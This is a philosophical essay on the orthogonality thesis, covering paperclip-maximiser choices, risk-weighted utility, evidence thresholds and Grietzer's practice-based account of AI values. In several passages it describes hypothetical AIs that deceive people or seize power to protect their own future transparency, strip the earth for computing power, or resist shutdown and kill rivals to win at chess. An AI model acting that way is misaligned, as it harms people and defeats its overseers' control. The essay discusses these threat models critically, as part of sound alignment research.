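Suppose the agent is told to make as many paperclips as possible and has two plans. Plan C makes 1,000 paperclips but wrecks a neighbour's workshop, while plan D makes 990 and leaves the workshop intact. Most human managers would choose plan D, although the instruction does not mention workshops.

If the agent's utility is the number of paperclips, plan C scores 1,000 and plan D scores 990, so the agent prefers C. If the agent also values the workshop as much as w paperclips, plan D scores 990 + w, and the agent prefers D whenever w is more than 10.

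An agent that cared only about paperclips would still spare a workshop if it could make 50 more paperclips there next year. Its goal doesn't include any value the workshop has for other reasons, such as providing a neighbour's living.

The same gap appears in ordinary reasoning about means. Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements*, points out that breaking through a wall would let fresh air into a room, but it doesn't follow that anyone who wants fresh air should break through the wall, because the side effects may outweigh the benefit. Schurz thinks an end supports a means only if the means is necessary, as some opening to the outside is, or optimal, as opening a window is. He concedes that calling a means optimal is, strictly speaking, an evaluation, because it requires weighing all the consequences against one another.

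This concession supports the critics, because an agent usually has more than one way to reach its goal. Even an agent that ignores the workshop chooses as if w were 0. Whether or not that counts as judging the workshop worthless, a w of 0 determines the choice as fully as a w of 11 does. So does a w of −20, the value for an agent that enjoys wrecking things. That agent would still choose plan C if both plans made the same number of paperclips.

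### A certain thousand or an even chance of 2,500

Plans also differ in risk. Suppose one plan makes 1,000 paperclips for certain, while another has an even chance of making 2,500 or none. If the agent's utility is the number of paperclips, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2,500 = 1,250, so the agent chooses the gamble. If its utility is the square root of that number, each further paperclip adds less utility than the one before. The certain plan then has a utility of √1,000, or about 31.6, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √2,500 = 25, so the agent chooses the certain plan.

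Suppose two agents want as many paperclips as possible, but one values an outcome by the number of paperclips and the other by the square root of that number. They will always agree when they are certain of the results, because a larger number has a larger square root. To compare gambles, they also need to know how much better one outcome is than another, and the goal of making as many paperclips as possible doesn't specify that.

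Often the difference won't matter. An agent that can commit to a thousand independent gambles of this kind will almost certainly end up with far more than a million paperclips, probably about 1,250,000, and both agents would choose that over a certain million. The goal leaves the choice open mainly when the agent can gamble only once, or when all its gambles will succeed or fail together.

### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

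The square-root agent avoids risk because it values each additional paperclip less. But an agent could value every paperclip equally and still dislike risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers who would both choose one cup over a coin toss between two cups and none. The first can't tolerate more than one cup, while the second would enjoy another just as much but wants to be sure of having some coffee.

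Standard expected utility theory has to represent both people in the same way, by making the second cup add less utility than the first. This can have odd consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by Rabin (2000) about people who maximise expected utility. If they would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 however rich they were, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, even a billion dollars.

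The philosopher Lara Buchak therefore adds a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities, the agent's attitude to risk. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, starts from the worst outcome and adds the further benefits that the agent might get. Expected utility theory weights each further benefit by the probability of getting it. Buchak instead weights it by a function r of that probability:

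REU = u₁ + Σ r(Pᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

The outcomes are ordered from worst to best, and u₁ is the utility of the worst. Pᵢ is the probability of getting outcome i or something better, and the sum starts with the second-worst outcome. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to benefits it might not get.

Buchak applies the rule to a man who can take a dull, stable job, with a utility of 4, or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of giving him a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's. He is sure of at least 1 from the start-up, with an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least 2 more on top of that, and a 1% chance of a final 1. If r(p) = p², he values the start-up at 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1, or about 3.10,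 so he takes the stable job. A man who liked risk and had r(p) = √p would value the start-up at 4.88.

The worst outcome of the paperclip gamble is 0, and the chance of getting 2,500 more is one half. With linear utility and r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 0.5² × 2,500 = 625, less than the certain 1,000.

Buchak's agent and the square-root agent both choose the safe option here, but for different reasons, and changing the stakes can lead them to choose differently. Suppose each agent already has 10,000 paperclips and will add the new ones to its stock.

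| Agent | Value of the certain 1,000 | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | 11,000 | 11,250 | Gamble |
| Square-root utility | 104.9 | 105.9 | Gamble |
| Linear utility, r(p) = p² | 11,000 | 10,625 | Certain 1,000 |

The square-root agent now gambles because it already has so many paperclips that it values each of the next 2,500 nearly equally, while Buchak's agent still chooses the safe option.

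People make some choices that no utility function can fit. In the best-known case, devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. For someone who maximises expected utility, the first preference implies 0.11 × u($1m) is greater than 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0), while the second implies it is smaller. Buchak's rule can allow both preferences, because it lets someone give special weight to avoiding the 1% chance of nothing when they could have a million for certain.

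Buchak argues that nobody can reason about how to get what they value without settling on an attitude to risk, even if that attitude is r(p) = p. If that is right, an agent could have a complete utility function and accurate probabilities and still not know which plan to choose. Means-end reasoning does set some limits on attitudes to risk. Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026) attributes to Buchak the idea that an improvement in any possible outcome must count for something, though not necessarily in proportion to its probability. An agent that judged gambles only by their worst outcome would fail this test, since it would be indifferent between an even chance of 2,500 paperclips and an even chance of 2 million, with none otherwise in either case.

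### Paying to stay ignorant

Orthodox decision theorists object that Buchak's rule violates the sure-thing principle. The principle implies that if an agent would prefer one option to another after learning that an event had happened, and also after learning that it hadn't, the agent should prefer that option before learning which is true. Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, explains that agents who follow Buchak's rule can prefer the other option before they learn whether the event happened.

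Suppose an agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² can have 1,000 paperclips for certain or draw one of a hundred tickets. Ninety tickets pay 1,001 paperclips, nine pay 2,500 and one pays nothing. The agent values the draw at 0.99² × 1,001 + 0.09² × 1,499, which is about 993, so it takes the certain 1,000. But if it learned that its ticket was one of the ninety, it would prefer the ticket, which would pay 1,001. If it learned that its ticket was one of the other ten, it would value the 90% chance of 2,500 at 0.9² × 2,500 = 2,025, so again it would prefer the ticket.

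Someone could exploit this by letting the agent choose the certain 1,000, telling it which group its ticket is in, and then charging it half a paperclip to switch to the ticket. The agent would pay no matter which group it was told, and would end up with a ticket it could have had for nothing. An agent that foresaw this might instead pay six paperclips to avoid learning the group, because by its present standards 994 for certain is better than a draw worth 993.

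Briggs reports two replies that Buchak considers available. The first is that the agent can plan around its own later choices, and such an agent does pay to stay ignorant. Buchak denies that this is foolish, because an agent that knows it will switch doesn't have the option of refusing to pay and then keeping the 1,000. The second is that the agent can make a plan at the outset and stick to it, so that nobody can exploit it. Both replies have drawbacks. An intelligent agent that pays to know less seems to be doing something wrong, and an agent that sticks to its plan has to refuse the ticket when it would rather have it. Briggs thinks that each theory has strengths and weaknesses, and worries that Buchak's may count too many choices as rational.

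The orthogonality thesis can be true whichever view of risk is right. If the orthodox theorists are right, an agent has no separate attitude to risk, but its utility function must still specify how much each additional paperclip is worth. If Buchak is right, the agent also needs a risk function, r. One murderer may be cautious and another reckless, but neither attitude has to come from a moral judgement.

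### How sure is sure enough

An agent also has to decide when it knows enough to act. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) used this point to argue that even pure inquiry involves values. He began from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide how strong the evidence must be. Rudner thought this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also asked how sure the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had been that it wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

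A simple formula captures the idea. Suppose that acting on a hypothesis brings a gain G if the hypothesis is true and a loss L if it is false, while not acting brings neither. If p is the probability that it is true, acting is worthwhile when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, or in other words when

p > L/(L + G)

If selling the belt buckles would gain £100 and a defective batch would cost £300 in refunds, the seller should be more than 75% sure that the batch is sound. If selling an unsafe drug would do 999 times as much harm as selling a safe one would do good, the seller should be more than 99.9% sure that the drug is safe.

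In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people combine that probability with their own utilities. Jeffrey imagined tests showing that a batch of polio vaccine is fairly probably free of active virus. This may be good enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but not for a doctor inoculating a child. Both can use the reported probability, but declaring the batch safe or unsafe would fail one of them.

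Schurz discusses the case of six earthquake experts and an official whom an Italian court convicted in 2012 of giving people in L'Aquila the all-clear before a 2009 earthquake killed more than 300 of them. The experts, who were later acquitted, said they had made a more cautious statement. Schurz thinks experts in this position should tell people the risk and explain what it means for them. For example, if the chance of a severe earthquake is 5%, people should leave home if they consider the possible harm more than 20 times as bad as the trouble of leaving. A mother with young children might leave, while a farmer with animals to feed might stay.

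Rudner had already answered this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, so the problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that the difficulties with his own view might be fatal to it. Schurz thinks the regress soon ends, because a third level of uncertainty would make no practical difference. If a scientist is 95% sure that a risk lies between 4% and 6%, people can use 5% as their estimate, or they can use both limits. That seems right, but somebody still has to decide whether to rely on the middle of the range or prepare for the worse end, which is again partly a question of how cautious to be.

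Jeffrey's division of labour matches the separation of probabilities from utilities in the expected utility formula, so an ideal agent could follow it perfectly without ever treating an uncertain hypothesis as true. Real agents have limited time and memory, so they have to stop testing at some point and take many things for granted. Rudner's argument therefore applies better to them than to an ideal agent.

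Rudner meant that a mistake can be serious "in the typically ethical sense", but the formula works for any kind of gain and loss. Suppose a paperclip maximiser is considering a cheaper alloy. The saving would pay for 10 extra paperclips if the alloy is strong enough, and 990 paperclips would break if it isn't. The maximiser should be more than 99% sure that the alloy is strong enough before using it. Similarly, a pharmacist may want to be very sure that a bottle is harmless, and a poisoner that it is lethal. They could be equally good chemists, and both need a standard of evidence.

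### Better means and the best thing to do

Defenders of the thesis can also argue that much of the talk about better and worse means doesn't involve value judgements that threaten the thesis. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright held that judgements about how well an instrument serves a purpose can be objective. Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022) explain in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* that, on his view, such a judgement has an empirical part and a logical part. The empirical part is that a sharper knife chops vegetables more effectively. The logical part is that, given that somebody wants chopped vegetables, "better" just means more effective at chopping them, so even someone who hates vegetables can agree that the sharper knife is better for that purpose.

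Van Berkel and colleagues suggest ranking instruments by how often they have worked in the past. They note that this can mislead, since a person who has thrown one dart and hit the bullseye has a perfect record. They therefore require a minimum number of attempts. The record is a matter of fact, but how many attempts are enough may depend on how bad a failure would be, as Rudner argued.

Von Wright also distinguished a poor instrument, which doesn't serve its purpose well, from a bad one, which may serve it very well but have undesirable side effects, as when someone opens a parcel with a stolen knife. Counting paperclips is enough to show that plan C is a better means of making them than plan D. Whether plan C is also a bad means depends on what the workshop is worth, and von Wright's account doesn't settle that.

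Schurz fills this gap by making the advice conditional. He thinks experts can list the possible means and their side effects, then say which means to choose if someone accepts a certain end and weighs the benefits and drawbacks in a certain way. The person taking the advice supplies the values. Schurz criticises Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, for declaring in December 2020 that a hard Covid lockdown was "absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view". Facts about infections could not establish that without a view about how much freedom to give up for how much safety. A year later the academy presented two options, a lockdown for everyone or restrictions only for the unvaccinated, and people could prefer the second without rejecting the science.

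Conditional advice fits the orthogonality thesis well. The advice "if you value the workshop at more than 10 paperclips, choose plan D" is as useful to a vandal as to a good neighbour, as are the answers of the oracle that Armstrong imagined. But to act on its own behalf, an adviser would also need to know how much it values the workshop, and the goal "make paperclips" is not enough to settle that. Schurz's account therefore separates expertise from values but supports the critics' claim that choosing takes both.

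### Utility over whole histories

The defender's last reply is that the goal can cover the path as well as the outcome. A utility function can assign a number to each possible course of events, including what happens to the workshop, which chances the agent takes and whom it deceives, rather than just counting paperclips. An agent that maximises the expected value of such a function needs no extra values to choose a path, because the function already ranks the paths. If two paths have the same expected utility, the agent can pick either. On this view, the critics have shown only that "make paperclips" is an incomplete description of what an agent wants.

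Including more in the outcomes can even reconcile Allais's choices with the orthodox theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone who turns down a certain million and wins nothing may also feel regret. If winning nothing with regret is a worse outcome than winning nothing without it, the two common preferences are consistent, even without Buchak's r.

But this method can make almost any set of preferences consistent. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. One can remove the circle by treating "cocoa when tea was on offer" and "cocoa when coffee was on offer" as different drinks. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović notes Broome's earlier warning that if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, the requirements of rationality no longer rule anything out.

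The same objection applies to utility functions over histories. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, crediting the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that ranks the resulting history above all others. One such function assigns 1 unit of utility each time the agent does what it was going to do anyway, and 0 otherwise. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* mentions a creature that just twitches, which would count as maximising expected utility in this sense. Saying that the creature prefers histories in which it twitches doesn't explain why it twitches or predict what it will do next.

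One answer is that decision theory was never meant to choose how a decision is described. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that the standard theory assumes that the description includes everything relevant to the agent, and does not address whether the description is legitimate. This protects the theory from the charge of being empty, but it means that something other than the theory has to determine what matters in the choice.

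The charge also has little force against the paperclip maximiser. If the agent's utility must depend only on the final number of paperclips and rise with that number, it has to choose plan C over plan D. Choosing plan D with accurate beliefs would show that the description was wrong. The twitching creature's utility function is compatible with whatever the creature does because it was constructed from the creature's behaviour. The possibility claim needs only agents like the maximiser. But its defender can't then use a function like the creature's to show that a goal supplies everything an agent needs to choose, since that function only lists the choices. A short description such as "as many paperclips as possible" can help explain what an agent does, but it doesn't settle every choice until somebody adds weights and an attitude to risk.

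The critics are right that a goal stated in words leaves some choices open, and that better predictions alone won't settle them. Something has to rank the remaining options, and in a broad sense that is evaluative, even if it is only a number that a programmer typed in. But an agent could make all of those choices in a horrible way. It might enjoy wrecking the workshop, risk a whole town on a coin toss and insist on being 99.9% sure that its poison works. These arguments don't show that an agent with such appalling values would be any worse at planning.

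## Whether good action can be divided into means and ends

The arguments so far have mostly separated an action from the end it serves. Dewey objected to separating the two sharply, and Peli Grietzer goes further in *After Orthogonality*, a February 2026 essay in The Gradient. He argues that rational people don't have final goals, but instead fit their actions into practices such as mathematics, friendship and art, and want to take part in these well. He thinks that rational AIs shouldn't have final goals either.

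Grietzer starts by asking what the thinking in a good life is for. Suppose two friends have a frank talk. If the talk is good only because they chose it rationally, whatever comes of it, it becomes a kind of ritual, though friends do talk in order to become closer. If it is good only because of what it leads to, it is hard to say where the good of friendship is, since talking openly seems to be a large part of it. Grietzer answers that the talk belongs to the friendship roughly as a note belongs to a melody. It is part of what the friends value, and it also helps the friendship continue.

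### What a practice is

Grietzer, inspired by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, uses the word "practice" for a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources. In mathematics these might be proofs, the habit of checking for gaps, a sense of which proofs are elegant, and good notation. The network is a practice if actions that score well by its standards reliably lead to more actions that score well. A good proof, for instance, often gives other mathematicians a method they can use elsewhere.

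He sums up the reasoning of people engaged in a practice as "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes good mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a kind person promotes kindness by acting kindly. He calls this eudaimonic rationality, after the Greek word for an active, flourishing life.

Science illustrates the difference between being committed to a practice and pursuing a goal. Scientists who only wanted as many people as possible to believe the truth would have reason to use propaganda, bribery and fraud whenever these worked better than research papers. Grietzer, citing the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, says a community of such scientists would predictably do so. Scientists committed to the practice try to influence what others believe by doing good research. This also protects science from their mistakes, because good evidence is harder to find for a false theory than for a true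 one, while bribery works equally well for both.

### Tao on good mathematics

Grietzer's main example is an account of good mathematics by the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao lists many qualities that can make mathematics good, such as elegance, clarity and strong results. He thinks the very best work is also part of a larger mathematical story, which leads to more good mathematics of many kinds. Mathematicians have a sense, which Tao finds hard to define, that such work is "on to something".

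Someone could divide this account into an end and a means. The end would be a large number of elegant proofs and strong theorems. That work belonging to a larger story tends to produce them would be a matter of fact, and being part of the story would be valuable only as a means. Grietzer allows that such a split may be possible but finds it artificial. Tao instead tentatively conjectures that there may be a single notion of quality behind all kinds of good mathematics, since good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds.

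Grietzer thinks people often treat the benefits of something they value as evidence that it is worth caring about for itself. If freedom turns out to make people healthier and more comfortable, Grietzer would count that as evidence that freedom is worth caring about for itself, while somebody looking for a short list of final goals may conclude that freedom matters only because health and comfort do. Similarly, people defend research in quantum physics by pointing to the technology it made possible, without meaning that the research is worth no more than the technology.

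This is a good description of how people argue, but the inference from mutual support to goodness is doubtful. In a protection racket, fear, money and loyalty also support one another, and nobody takes that as evidence that the fear is good. Mutual support seems to count in favour of things only when people already have some reason to value them. Grietzer begins with qualities that seem good at first sight, such as clarity, so some evaluation has to come before the causal facts can count as evidence that something is good.

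### Excellence that leads to more excellence

A practice can have its own standard of excellence only if it meets what Grietzer calls the material efficacy condition. The condition requires a quality that usually accompanies simpler merits, such as elegance and clarity, and that tends to produce more of itself. In mathematics, the most excellent work a person could do must be roughly the work that leads to the most excellent mathematics overall.

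The comparison covers only mathematical work, so it excludes robbing a bank to fund a research institute, even though that might lead to more good mathematics than any theorem. Even within mathematics there are exceptions. In Grietzer's example, a billionaire promises to give $100 billion to mathematical research if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand. The long division would do more for mathematics than a brilliant proof, but nobody would call it excellent. Grietzer therefore claims only that the condition holds in ordinary circumstances.

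His earlier post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* (2023), uses acting to explain why some qualities would fail. Someone could become a great actor by first becoming president of the United States, since famous directors would then be eager to help. Or they could start in a regional theatre, act well, and be invited to work with better directors, who would teach them to act better still. If the second route were hopeless compared with the first, people who wanted to act well would have to spend their time seeking power. A quality can also fail by using up what it depends on. People who showed generosity by giving away everything they owned on the first day would have nothing left to give on the second, although they might inspire others.

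A reader of that post called the formula "meaningless, or tautological". It would be close to a tautology if every quality met the condition, but some don't. A better objection is that the formula doesn't specify which actions are kind or excellent. Grietzer suggests that a language model could rate actions at first, and that human experts could judge whether later versions capture the concept better. An AI trained this way would get its standard from those ratings, so the quality of that standard would depend on the raters' judgement.

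### A frank letter, a softened letter and a lie

Mathematics has its own subject matter, but people can be honest or dishonest about anything. Grietzer treats honesty and kindness as practices too, ones that affect how people go about all their other practices. For these he proposes a decision rule, which he describes as a first attempt. For honesty, it can be written as:

V(a) = f(honesty of a) + g(expected honesty of the agent's later actions)

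Here *a* is the action the agent is considering. Both f and g are bounded, so each can add only a limited amount, and the limit on g is lower.

Suppose an adviser must write to a manager about a failed project. A frank letter would annoy the manager, who would then ask for fewer reports. A slightly softened letter would keep the manager listening, so the adviser could write many more honest reports. A flattering lie would get the adviser put in charge of all the firm's reports, which would give the adviser the most opportunities to be honest in future. Suppose also that present honesty can add between 0 and 10 points, and future honesty between 0 and 3.

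| Letter | Present honesty | Future honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Slightly softened | 7 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Lie | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The adviser sends the softened letter, giving up 1 point of present honesty for 1.5 points of future honesty. It doesn't tell the lie, because no amount of future honesty can make up for losing more than 3 points now. The promotion might be worth 50 points, so without the lower limit the adviser would tell the lie.

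Grietzer wants this kind of rule because he thinks the obvious alternatives are dangerous or weak. An AI that wanted to be as transparent as possible over its lifetime might deceive people now, or even seize power, to stop anyone from making it less transparent later. A flat ban on lying gives an AI no reason to become more honest, and many researchers suspect that an advanced AI would find a way around it. Under Grietzer's rule, the AI tries to stay honest but won't commit a serious deception to do so.

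The agent loses little by this limit if it can nearly always act in a way that is very honest and also builds a lot of future honesty. When it can't, Grietzer welcomes the loss, because he doubts that ruthlessly maximising future honesty or kindness would produce what people mean by those words. He also mentions a fuller version of the rule, with a third part that covers the future honesty of everyone else.

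The rule doesn't cover harms unrelated to honesty. The same gap came up in the discussion of *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), a proposal to give AIs virtues such as integrity and kindness. One reader asked whether anybody would want the American aviation regulator to be run by an AI that was firmly committed to honesty and fairness but didn't think hard about consequences. Another replied that a machine that cared only about preventing crashes would destroy all the planes. The adviser's rule doesn't cover crashes, so an adviser that worked for an airline would need at least one more value, such as concern for the passengers.

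### Whether the rule is a utility function

The rule gives each action a number and selects the action with the highest, which looks much like maximising utility. Grietzer accepts in a note that one can describe people who reason in his way as maximising expected utility, though the utility function will look unnatural. The agents he criticises have utility functions in which the value of a whole course of events hardly depends on whether the agent itself performs a given action, if everything else stays the same. A paperclip maximiser doesn't care who makes the paperclips, whereas the adviser cares a great deal about whether it tells the lie itself.

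A utility function over whole histories can represent such an agent, and it need not be an empty one constructed afterwards to fit whatever the agent did. If the honesty ratings in the table are correct, an adviser that tells the lie has broken the rule.

The adviser's preferences can conflict over time, because a different action counts as the present one each day. Suppose the adviser learns today that telling a lie tomorrow would make it much more honest overall. Today, that lie is just one of many later actions, so the adviser would like its future self to tell it. Tomorrow the lie will be the present action, and the adviser will refuse. No single utility function over histories fits both preferences. A paperclip maximiser whose goal and beliefs stayed the same would not disagree with itself in this way. Grietzer could reply that arranging to lie tomorrow is already dishonest, so the adviser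 would rate the arrangement low today.

Even with this complication, the rule resembles the planner's utility function in that it leaves x open, and a designer could choose something other than honesty for x.

### Pens, amphetamines and the planet

Grietzer raises several doubts himself. A mathematician writing a proof is doing mathematics, but it is less clear whether she is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. For an AI mathematician, the corresponding steps might be opening a programming tool, searching for new papers and using up the earth to build computers. If the last of these counts as doing mathematics, "promote mathematics mathematically" is no safer than an ordinary goal. Grietzer thinks that practices have natural boundaries that would exclude this last step, but he admits that the question is complex.

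Mathematicians also need someone to build and pay for their offices. Grietzer calls this kind of work a support practice and thinks it can have its own standards. A good couples' therapist, for example, contributes to a relationship without being part of it. He proposes that AI alignment theory should mainly be about support practices, because people want AIs to help them live their own lives.

A support practice can still harm outsiders. Grietzer imagines an AI therapist that looks after a couple on Mars extremely well and takes the earth apart for computing power to look after them better. The standards of couples' therapy don't clearly forbid this. He answers that people and AIs should go about every practice carefully, kindly, honestly and peacefully. That would protect the earth, but the protection comes from these moral virtues, and an AI could be excellent at mathematics or therapy,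 by the standards of the practice, without having any of them.

### Caring about the result

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied briefly to Grietzer's formula in May 2026, after a reader recommended it in the discussion of his *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions*. Byrnes doubts that virtues are enough for very difficult work. He expects that whoever proves the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, will be intensely curious about why it is true, or perhaps desperate for fame, and will be thinking about the result they want rather than about being a good mathematician. He thinks the same is true of the climate activists who achieve the most. He calls this a "lightly-held opinion".

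Grietzer can accept much of this. Curiosity about a problem is a normal part of doing mathematics well, and someone can care intensely about an answer and still refuse to steal it from a colleague. But someone who wants only fame has no such reason to refuse, and may be just as good at mathematics. If Byrnes is right that solving hard problems requires a direct desire for results, a capable AI would need that desire alongside its virtues.

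Byrnes worries about combining desires for outcomes with virtue-like motives. He imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with pleasure and also wants to follow social norms. It might gradually shift the norms until they allowed what it wanted, without ever clearly breaking one. He finds virtue-like motives more "squishy and slippery" than desires for outcomes, and fears that the desires for outcomes would eventually override them.

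The adviser with the letters could have the same problem. If its readers get used to softened letters and start to rate them as fully honest, the adviser can soften its next letter a little more without losing points. After enough letters, it may write something its first readers would have called a lie. A designer could prevent this by never letting the rating standards change, but Grietzer wants a practice to improve its own standards, as Tao says mathematicians continually do.

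### What Grietzer denies

Despite the title of his essay, Grietzer doesn't deny that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. He writes that such maximisers "may well be a natural type of agent" and that agents who follow practices are highly natural too. When he says that rational AIs shouldn't have goals, he is advising the people who build them, who would hardly need the advice if AIs with goals were impossible. If he is right that people have no final goal, they can't be plotted on Bostrom's graph. But the possibility claim doesn't require every intelligent agent to have a final goal.

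Grietzer does deny both that a mature AI has to be a maximiser and that human values are an arbitrary and fragile target for its designers. He thinks they look fragile because researchers try to turn them into quantities. For example, if Aristotle's work is among the greatest philosophy, someone who wanted to maximise philosophical excellence would have to ask whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece. Grietzer thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers, and that philosophers trying to do good work never need to ask them. A maximiser could still pursue one of those answers brilliantly, just as it could pursue an arbitrary definition of a good library.

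Grietzer also expects practices to be more stable than goals. He imagines a government that tries to promote democracy with a secret police force, and pays the force more whenever it convincingly reports an enemy of democracy. The force has an incentive to report more enemies, and it may end up controlling the government's policy. If every part of the government had to act democratically, none could gain power this way. Grietzer thinks that the internal parts of an AI that valued only results could take it over in the same way. His argument bears on which AIs people are likely to build and how long their values would last. He argues by analogy, however, and the democratic government would also need some way to notice a part that was only pretending to act democratically.

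One of his arguments becomes weaker as agents become more intelligent. He thinks people should usually try to improve a practice by contributing good work to it, partly because nobody can predict how the whole practice will develop. He concedes that this argument may not deter a godlike agent able to simulate whole civilisations. The people who worry most about the orthogonality thesis are worried about agents closer to that level of intelligence.

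### Cruelty by cruel means

Someone could also practise cruelty. A gang might beat its recruits, who become harder and later beat the next recruits in more inventive ways. The gang has standards for judging a beating, older members who teach the younger ones, and a fearsome reputation that brings in money and more recruits. Cruel acts that score well by those standards lead to more cruel acts, as Grietzer's definition requires. He admits that some forms of "anti-excellence" can promote themselves.

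His decision rule works for the gang as well. Suppose its leader gives a savage beating 8 points for present cruelty and 1 for future cruelty. A slightly milder beating, which leaves the recruit fit to beat others, gets 7 and 2.5. An act of kindness would attract the most recruits, but it gets only 1 and 3. The leader chooses the milder beating and refuses to be kind, just as the adviser refused to lie. Both refuse to give up much of what they value now for more of it later, and the rule favours neither of them.

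Deception is a harder case, because it relies on trust. If everyone lied most of the time, nobody would believe anyone and lying would achieve little. Honesty becomes easier as more people are honest, so Grietzer's condition favours it over deception as a practice for a whole society. But a small group of swindlers among honest people can do very well. Each fraud brings in money, experience and contacts for the next, and the swindlers can use deception to recruit and train others. A single deceptive AI surrounded by trusting people would be in the same position.

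## Whether a general intelligence would revise its goals

A swindler can stop to ask whether fraud is any way to live, and some swindlers reform. Critics of the orthogonality thesis expect a machine that outthinks people at everything else to ask such questions too. Müller and Cannon turn this expectation into an objection to what they regard as the standard argument that AI threatens human existence:

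1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two premises. An argument can fail this way even if each premise is true. Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that no feathers are dark.

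People who claim that a machine could escape human control usually imagine a mind like a human one but far more capable. Such a mind has general intelligence, which can question goals, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which only works out how to achieve them. Müller and Cannon accept both claims if each uses "intelligence" in its own sense. But a machine with general intelligence might give up a bad goal, and a machine with only instrumental intelligence might never escape human control, so the two claims don't imply that any machine would both escape and keep a bad goal. Müller and Cannon add that treating instrumental intelligence as a part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the thesis would then be true only of that part.

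They don't conclude that AI is safe. A purely instrumental system could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they acknowledge that their argument may contain a mistake.

### Stepping off the chessboard

Müller and Cannon think escape takes general intelligence because of what they call frames. A frame is the range of things an agent treats as relevant to its problem. A chess program can play better than any human without any information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like. It would have to consider things outside that frame to threaten anyone.

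The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer told to play as well as possible. It works out that more computing power and a secure supply of electricity would improve its play, and it may eventually decide to kill everyone who could get in its way. Müller and Cannon reply that people who step outside the frame of a game may change their goals as well as find better ways to win. An adult playing against a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win, or may stop playing because something more important has come up.

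They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier and general intelligence to the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to follow orders and stay alive, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is. She may realise that it is better to lose this battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon use an improved version of AlphaGo to show where they think the standard picture becomes arbitrary. In that picture, the program can think that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly cannot think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They ask why a program that can work out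 what is relevant would stop before it saw the relevance of reflecting on its goals.

The example of the general helps them less than it first appears to. She gives up the battle because doing so will help to win the war, so she has changed only an instrumental goal. She could also ask whether the war is worth winning, but her skill on the battlefield doesn't require it. This suggests a non-arbitrary line between the thoughts a program would look for and those it wouldn't. A program that looks only for ways to win has reason to consider being turned off, because doing so helps it predict which actions will lead to a win. It has no reason to look for the thought that some things matter more than winning, since that doesn't help with the prediction. It might still come across that thought, which leaves the question of what it would do then.

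### Understanding without caring

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because a system that outperforms people in practically every field must be able to think about ethics. He rejects the idea that it might revise its goals and then fail to act on the new ones, because AI researchers use "goal" to mean whatever the system acts to achieve. He expects it to reflect on its final goals at least sometimes, but to revise them rarely or never. How often it reflects on them may depend on its design.

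To explain why, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. The Go program can consider any statement that people can, but more intelligence doesn't make every conclusion easier to reach. A clever agent, for example, is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon's list includes the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. Häggström says that for an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so the statement is false and the agent is right to reject it.

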